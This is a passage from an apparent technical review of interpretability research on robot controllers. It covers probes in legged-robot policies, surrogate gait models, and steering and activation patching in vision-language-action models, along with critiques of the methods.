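Studying a finished network doesn't show how its activity patterns developed. In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) followed a controller through training. They built a flexible robot arm with artificial muscles that contract when an electric current heats them. They trained its controller, which had a recurrent layer of 512 units, with SAC in MuJoCo and then moved it to the real arm. Its average error in reaching a target was below 5 millimeters.

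After about 2,000 training episodes, several things changed almost at once:

- The arm began to reach its targets accurately.
- Stable rotations appeared in the recurrent activity.
- Activity spread over more of the units.
- Activity before and during the movement separated into nearly perpendicular directions.

The jump occurred with every combination of sensors, though its timing varied slightly between seeds. It also occurred in networks with no memory, so it doesn't depend on recurrence, although those networks had weaker rotations and reached less accurately.

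Chen and colleagues compare the sudden change in the network's activity to a moment of insight. A simpler explanation is that the task has a threshold. During training, the arm earned a bonus and received a new target only when it came within a set distance of the current one. A small improvement that brings the arm within that distance can greatly increase the reward and expose the network to new situations. Activity would then change suddenly because the arm moves differently. One way to test this would be to replay the same observations to controllers saved throughout training. If the activity still jumps, the network itself has changed abruptly.

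The rotations in reaching are harder to dismiss than those in walking, because a single reach doesn't repeat. Chen and colleagues reconstructed the movement that the strongest rotation alone would cause, and it was nearly perpendicular to the direction of the reach. They conclude that the rotations correct the arm's path. A nearly perpendicular movement could also arise by chance, since half of all random directions in space lie within 30 degrees of perpendicular to a given line. The better evidence is that cutting the output connections of the units that drive the rotation increased the error more than cutting those of random units.

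### What a small body could show

A controller with no memory will also produce loops in its activity on Hopper or HalfCheetah, since that activity repeats whenever its inputs do. After a push, the activity will return to the loop as long as the gait is a stable limit cycle.

A network needs memory to have fixed points in its own activity, but the body it controls can be small. Wang and colleagues trained several kinds of recurrent network on HalfCheetah, and the same search for fixed points would work on those networks. However, the standard tasks require little use of memory. Hiding Hopper's six velocities would force the controller to estimate them from earlier positions. Adding random pushes would also make it react to forces that no sensor measures directly, as ANYmal must. Training controllers on this version of Hopper with dozens of seeds would show whether fragile ones really have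 more saddle points.

A network can reuse activity across tasks only if it learns several behaviors. *De novo motor learning creates structure in neural activity that shapes adaptation* tested the effect of the number of behaviors separately from that of the body, using networks that learned one to four movements. All performed about equally well, but the networks that learned more movements had more constrained and more robust activity. HalfCheetah with the five obstacles used by Vacher and colleagues could provide the same kind of variety in a simulated body.

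The comparison with real rats is the only result in this section that clearly depends on a large body, because the simulated animal has to reproduce the recorded movements. Larger bodies are still worth studying for their own sake. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) uses interventions to trace pathways through the 3,609 recurrent units that drive a simulated humanoid. The units are labeled according to a map of neural connections. This network has far more units that could store a rhythm than Hopper's controller does, so it is an especially good candidate for the constant-input test.

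## Controllers for real legged robots and large vision-language-action models

Results from a small simulated body can carry over to a larger robot in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

- A controller transfers when the trained network itself runs on another body, for example when a policy trained in simulation drives a real robot.
- A method transfers when researchers apply the same kind of analysis, such as a probe, to another controller.
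- A finding transfers when a mechanism from one controller, such as a thigh torque that pushes against the torso's tilt, turns up in another.

For Swimmer and Hopper to help us understand how larger robots work, findings must transfer to those robots, not just controllers and methods. A controller can transfer without anyone understanding it, and a method can transfer but produce completely different results on the new robot.

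### Probes in a humanoid and a Unitree Go1

*SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains controllers that climb stairs without a camera or any other terrain sensor, and runs them on two real robots, a humanoid and the four-legged Unitree Go1. Every 20 milliseconds, the humanoid's controller receives 50 numbers: the body's turning speed, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the commanded velocity, the joint angles and speeds, the previous action and a clock signal for the gait. None of these describes the ground, so the network can detect a stair only from how the body moves after a foot hits it. This requires memory, which Hopper's controller does not need.

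The observation passes through these layers:

recurrent layer (256 units) → shared layer (256) → first hidden layer (256) → second hidden layer (128) → joint targets

During training, an extra branch takes the shared layer's output and predicts the body's velocity, the observation and the ground heights at 54 points near the robot, all one step ahead. Training to reduce its prediction errors adjusts the recurrent and shared layers, which pushes them to retain information about the terrain. The two hidden layers never receive the predictions, and the finished controller runs without the branch.

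Pan and colleagues then froze the network and fitted linear probes to the shared layer and both hidden layers. Each probe predicts a quantity from a layer's activity h as a weighted sum,

prediction = w · h + c

with a penalty that keeps the weights small. They tested the probes in simulated environments that they had not used for fitting. The score is

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the quantity)

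which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The table gives scores for the humanoid's second hidden layer, the last one before the action. The probes predicted either the true value from the simulator or the training branch's estimate of it.

| Quantity | Part of the input? | R², true value | R², branch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous action | yes | 0.97 | 1.00 |
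| Forward and sideways velocity of the body | no | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Joint speeds | yes | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Turning speed of the body | yes | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Slope of the ground ahead | no | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Ground heights | no | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The 0.92 for ground heights measures how well a probe recovers the network's own estimate of the terrain, which may be wrong. If the heights had a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, a typical error would be about 3 centimeters against that estimate and 7 centimeters against the real ground.

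The two robots differed in what the second hidden layer retained:

| Quantity | Humanoid | Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of gravity, true value | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Ground heights, branch's estimate | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Pan and colleagues suggest that the Go1 represents terrain more through the tilt of its body, while the humanoid represents the ground more explicitly. They may be right, but R² also depends on how much the predicted quantity varies. A probe that is typically off by 2 degrees gets an R² of 0.69 if the tilt's standard deviation is 3.6 degrees, and 0.85 if it is 5.2 degrees. The Go1 could therefore score higher because a four-legged body tilts more on stairs.

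The branch's estimate also shows how terrain information builds up. When the humanoid's foot first hit a stair, the branch estimated a slope of 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. The estimate overshot to more than 0.5 radians after 0.42 seconds, then moved toward the true value about a second after the first contact, once a foot stood on the first step. This is a single recorded event, but Hopper doesn't need to build up such an estimate because it moves on flat ground with nearly complete observations.

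### Decodable information may have no effect

A quantity is decodable from a layer if a probe can recover it from the layer's activity, and linearly decodable if a weighted sum of that activity is enough. We would expect some of these results even if the network didn't use the quantity. The direction of gravity is one of the inputs, so the network only has to pass it on. The body's velocity is not an input, but the commanded velocity is, and a robot that follows its commands moves at roughly that velocity.

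Pan and colleagues consider it important that the terrain estimate can still be read from both hidden layers, which the training branch doesn't adjust directly. However, these layers compute their activity from the shared layer, and even random weights can preserve information. If the shared layer's activity varies in fewer than 128 directions, a random linear map to 128 units will preserve almost all of that information. Probing an untrained pair of hidden layers would provide the baseline.

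The size of the output provides another reason for caution. The 50 observations imply 13 driven joints. With the usual linear output layer,

action = W × h + b

W has 13 rows, so at most 13 of the 128 independent directions in h can change the action. A probe can read terrain from the other 115, but activity there doesn't affect the current action, and it can't affect later ones because the second hidden layer has no memory. Comparing the probe's weights with W would therefore be a quick first check. A causal test would be to remove the terrain directions from the activity and check whether the foot rises too little at the next stair.

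Indirect evidence suggests that terrain information helps. The blind humanoid controller reached an average terrain level of 5.5 on the difficulty scale used in training, compared with 4.2 for a blind network without memory and 5.9 for a recurrent network that received the real ground heights. Training without the extra branch also gave worse results. These comparisons suggest that memory and the training signal help the robot learn, but they don't identify what the finished network uses.

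*Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) tests which information controllers use when they imitate reference motions. The reference reaches the controller through two encoders, one that describes the motion by its frequencies and one with no built-in structure. The researchers shuffled one encoder's output among 1,000 simulated robots at every control step, so each robot received realistic values that belonged to another. The humanoid relied mainly on the unstructured encoder and the quadruped on the frequency encoder. Yet when the researchers trained the quadruped with only one encoder, the unstructured one worked better. As with SAC and the torso height sensor, a trained controller can rely on information other than what would serve the task best.

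### Quadruped gaits as readable models

Acero and Li explained how four networks map observations to actions, without analyzing the hidden layers. The networks made a simulated Unitree A1 walk, trot, pace and bound. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together. In a pace, the two legs on each side move together, and in a bound, the front legs move together and so do the hind legs. Acero and Li fitted the additive EBMs and short formulas compared earlier with the HalfCheetah surrogates, as well as gradient boosting machines (GBMs), which add up many small decision trees. The table gives the R² of each fitted model's actions.

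| Copy | Walk | Trot | Pace | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.979 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
| GBM | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| Formula | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.656 |

Each network had trained on 205 hours of simulated movement, but ten minutes of data were enough to make each copy. The copies describe only part of what the networks can do, because their data covered forward commands from 0 to 0.75 meters per second, while the networks had trained on commands from −1 to 1.

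The robot's previous action was the most important input in most of the GBMs. If consecutive actions have a correlation of 0.95, repeating the last action already gives an R² of 0.90. But the GBMs did more than repeat the last action, since they, like the EBMs, kept the robot moving for whole episodes without the network.

*Acrobotics* (2025) gives some independent evidence that the previous action matters. It trained parkour controllers for a quadruped, each with one input set to zero, and performance dropped most without the body's velocity, the joint angles or the previous action. It compared these controllers with only four briefly trained reference controllers, so it may have missed smaller effects of other inputs.

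Another important input in Acero and Li's copies was the signal for the current stage of the gait, which comes from a small state machine called a "reward machine". The original network is given this signal, so a copy's dependence on it is not evidence that the network developed phases on its own, which is what Yasui and colleagues concluded had happened in HalfCheetah.

One term in the trotting EBM does concern coordination between legs. It makes the action of the front left hip depend on the last command and actual angle of the thigh in the hind right leg, which moves together with the front left leg in a trot. The term has almost no effect unless the command and the angle have opposite signs. A leg that lags behind its command like this may be carrying weight, so the hip could be responding to the load on the hind right leg. This is a guess, and nobody has removed the term to see whether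 the trot changes.

The formulas failed on their own, but they could control the robot at most time steps if the network took over often enough. Performance collapsed when the network supplied fewer than one action in six for walking and trotting, or one in four for pacing and bounding. At 50 actions per second, the robot needed a correction every 120 milliseconds for the first two gaits and every 80 milliseconds for the other two. This interval is a useful measure for any surrogate, including one for Hopper, because it shows how long the surrogate's errors can accumulate before the body can no longer recover.

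### From joint angles to images and instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the banana" and outputs robot movements. Researchers usually start from a model trained on images and text and train it further to imitate recorded robot movements. OpenVLA, one of the models in the studies below, has 7 billion parameters, about 100,000 times as many as the 69,635 in the Hopper network.

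A VLA's input is a long series of tokens, each standing for an image patch, a piece of text or part of the robot's state, whereas a task like Hopper provides a few numbers with physical names. Every token has its own activity in every layer, so a researcher has to specify which tokens and layers to examine. Many VLAs also have a separate network, the action expert, that takes the main network's activity as input and generates a series of future actions at once.

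These studies use robot arms, which don't have to balance, so researchers ask which object the model selects and where it reaches, rather than what keeps a body upright. Words in the instruction make some internal quantities easier to look for. But *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that a language model's output vocabulary helps researchers read its intermediate layers, whereas a VLA outputs movements. It also warns against assuming that a VLA's features separate neatly into human concepts.

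### Steering by internal directions

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the vocabulary anyway, because VLAs keep much of it from their earlier training. The feed-forward part of each layer computes

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

where aᵢ is the activity of unit i and wᵢ is a fixed vector. The researchers listed the words that each wᵢ makes more likely and picked out groups of units whose words had a theme, such as "fast" or "up". They then held those units at a constant value while the robot worked, much as Li and colleagues had done with units in Ant and Cassie.

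OpenVLA was steered in simulation on ten tasks, with ten runs per task for each setting. Steering with the "fast" groups produced movements on average 28 percent larger than steering with the "slow" groups. This comparison doesn't show how far either departed from normal behavior.

They also tested a smaller VLA, π₀-FAST, on a real UR5 arm, after training it on demonstrations in which a person carried a toy at different heights or speeds. Steering with "low" units gave the lowest paths, and steering with "slow" units gave the smallest steps. Steering with "high", "fast" or random units had little effect. The Ant and Cassie experiments lacked this random-unit control. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done. This test therefore shows how steering changes the model's actions for given observations,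 but not how the arm would behave if it followed the steered commands.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, steered toward success rather than toward a named movement. For each task, they collected up to ten successful and ten failed runs of a VLA called π₀.₅ and trained linear classifiers to tell the two apart from activity in the action expert. They then used the classifier's weights w as a direction:

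new h = h ± α × |h| × w / |w|

On 15 simulated tasks with unfamiliar scenes or layouts, the average success rate rose from 44.4 to 66.2 percent, while with a random direction it was 44.0 percent. On two real tasks with 50 attempts each, the success rate rose from 18 to 38 percent. Lei and colleagues chose the strength α separately for each task in preliminary runs.

The signs are the clearest evidence in any of these studies that a probe can predict behavior without explaining it. The classifiers were trained so that w points toward failure, so subtracting it should help. But Lei and colleagues ended up adding it on six of the 15 tasks, and five of those six improved, one from 39 to 90 percent. They also added it on both real tasks. They caution that a direction can predict an outcome without being the right one to change it.

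The directions didn't always work on a changed version of the same task either. One raised success from 62 to 86 percent when objects had moved, because the robot failed in both versions by gripping a bowl poorly. Another, from a task in which the robot confused soup with butter, lowered success in a changed version where the robot confused soup with salad dressing.

### Sparse features that signal failure

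The method in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, called MIND, uses a sparse autoencoder to split a VLA's activity into features. It then works as follows:

1. List possible concepts in advance, such as "object grasped" or "gripper about to close".
2. Give a feature the name of a concept if the concept holds nearly every time the feature is active.
3. Keep the name only if this remains true at least 90 percent of the time in new runs.
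4. For features named after a movement, hold the feature at a high value and see whether the arm makes that movement.
5. Train a failure alarm on the activity of the named features.

Steps 3 and 4 address two weaknesses in the HalfCheetah work of Wang and colleagues. Their "stumble" conditions held for most of the run, and they did not test whether the neuron affected the gait. In OpenVLA, holding a single feature at a fixed value had the predicted effect for 12 of 14 movement concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent, while holding random features barely moved the arm.

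In π₀.₅, the features moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Holding the feature for movement along +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 percent, while with random features the share was 48 percent. The researchers found the same reversal in ordinary probes and attribute it to how π₀.₅ encodes its decisions. Only an intervention could show the sign of a feature's effect, as with the failure directions of Lei and colleagues.

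The researchers compared alarms by the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. For π₀.₅ in simulation, this was 0.991 with the named features and 0.988 with the full activity. The named features gave false alarms in 3 percent of successful runs, compared with 6 percent for the full activity, and raised the alarm a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25. Their main advantage is that each alarm comes with feature names.

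Those names rarely identified the type of failure. A language model that turned them into short diagnoses got the type right in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. On a real robot, the main alarms were not clearly better than chance, partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trains an autoencoder on 500 runs to look for features linked to success or failure. The autoencoder has 2,048 features and keeps only the 64 most active at a time.

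### Where a VLA represents the target

Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. To reach left, the model has to combine the layout of the scene with the requested object:

target location = layout(requested object)

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) traces where three VLAs (π₀.₅, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2) represent each of these quantities. The researchers used activation patching, which copies activity from one run into another and measures how the movement changes. They varied the run that supplied the activity in three ways, and the table shows where the arm should reach if the copied activity carries only the layout, only the requested object or only the target location.

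| Run that supplies the activity | Layout | Object | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fruits swapped, asks for the banana | right | right | left |
| B: same scene, asks for the banana | left | right | right |
| C: fruits swapped, asks for the apple | right | left | right |

Each quantity predicts a different pattern over the three comparisons, so together they can separate explanations that a single comparison can't. The measured shift E is the fraction of the way that the movement changes toward the other object. If the arm normally ends 20 centimeters to the left, would end 20 to the right when asked for the banana, and ends 10 to the right after patching, then it has covered 30 of the 40 centimeters and E is 0.75. (The study applies the same idea to the whole path.)

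The researchers ran more than 775,000 of these interventions on 13 pairs of household objects. In the early layers, image tokens encoded the layout, and the noun in the instruction encoded which object was requested. In later layers, text tokens encoded the target location, including the tokens for ordinary words such as "the". In MolmoAct2, copying four text tokens at one layer had 89 percent of the effect of copying all of them. In π₀.₅, image tokens also encoded the location, because the model's design lets them take in information from the instruction.

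The action expert received the object's location mainly through one to three neighboring layers. In MolmoBot, copying only the activity that the action expert reads from layer 24 moved the arm more than halfway to the other object, and copying three layers moved it close to 70 percent of the way. Comparison A produced almost no shift there (at most 0.022), as expected if the action expert receives the object's location rather than its identity or the layout. The other layers combined still had some influence.

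The researchers then used this explanation to train a MolmoBot whose action expert reads only layers 23 to 25 of 36. It succeeded in 46.7 percent of 3,000 simulated runs, compared with 46.9 percent for the original, and needed a third less computation. As a control, they adapted the original model to read a single layer. Its success rate was 44.5 percent with layer 24 and 17.8 percent with layer 12. On a real arm, a restricted π₀.₅ succeeded in 67 of 100 attempts and the full version in 64.

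The patching covers only the first moment of each run, with two possible target locations. It doesn't show how the arm grasps or corrects a slip. But the restricted models complete whole tasks, so the same layers seem to be enough for the later stages too.

This design could also be used on Hopper. In several of SMoSE's rules, the foot torque depends mostly on the difference between the torso's tilt and the thigh angle. If a hidden layer of a Hopper network encodes only that difference, copying its activity from a state where both angles have increased equally should leave the foot torque unchanged, while copying from a state where only one has changed should alter it. A simulator can produce such states exactly, but that kind of control is much harder with real household objects.

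### Which findings have transferred?

Methods for studying Swimmer and Hopper controllers have carried over to larger robots, and have often improved. Researchers now test probes in separate environments, surrogates can control a four-legged robot in simulation, and studies of interventions often include random controls and trials on real robots. But no published study appears to have taken a mechanism found in a trained Swimmer or Hopper network and looked for it in a larger robot's controller.

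The closest work tests whether a simple controller is enough for a larger body. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains* (Paigwar, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) trained a linear rule with augmented random search, as Mania and colleagues had done on Hopper. The rule makes the Stoch 2 quadruped walk on slopes and withstand pushes in simulation. *Gait Library Synthesis for Quadruped Robots via Augmented Random Search* (2019) had already used linear rules for several gaits on the physical robot. In both cases the rule chooses a path for each step and a separate controller moves the joints along it, so a linear rule was enough only with more built-in help than it had on Hopper.

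Fixed rhythms have also been used on real robots. Sine waves drove the elastic quadruped, and *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (Jia, Roche and How, 2026) combines a learned periodic motion for each joint with a limited amount of learned feedback. These results show that the design works, but not that an ordinary network trained on the same robot learns to separate rhythm from feedback.

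The worm circuit's rule did not survive the move to four legs, for which Bhattasali and colleagues needed a different circuit.

Limit cycle theory has transferred best, though it didn't originate with the small tasks. In *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare the robot's state at the same point in successive strides, the same kind of comparison that the factor λ describes for Hopper's landings. They use this analysis to explain why a network can learn to walk from very little data, and a few seconds of demonstration were enough to train several gaits for a real quadruped.

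SMoSE's thigh rule, which opposes the torso's tilt throughout the hop, is probably the best candidate for a direct test. The equivalent joint in the humanoid of Pan and colleagues is the hip of the supporting leg. One would calculate how the hip's target angle changes in response to a small forward tilt at many points in the stride, convert that change into torque, and check whether the torque always opposes the tilt. If the response disappears or reverses during part of the stride, the Hopper finding doesn't extend to that robot.

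### What the small tasks leave out

Even a successful test of that kind would cover only balance. The standard Swimmer and Hopper tasks don't require much of what the larger controllers do:

| Missing from the small tasks | What a larger controller has to do |
|---|---|
| Vision | find objects in camera images |
| Goals | turn an instruction into a target location |
| Terrain | place its feet on ground of varying height |
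| Delay | act before all the relevant information has arrived |
| Memory | combine evidence from several contacts |
| Several skills | choose between movements such as reaching, grasping and placing |

The full MolmoBot takes about 0.3 seconds to compute one series of actions, even on a fast graphics processor. Hopper's controller would choose 39 actions in that time, each based on a new observation. A robot arm can follow a short plan while the model computes the next one, but an unstable body needs a faster low-level controller.

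Researchers could add most of these features to a small body one at a time. A Hopper with a recurrent controller that crosses steps it cannot see would need to build up an estimate of the ground, as the blind humanoid does. Researchers could train it from dozens of random seeds, replace its memory of a step with its memory of flat ground, and measure how high it lifts its foot at the next step.
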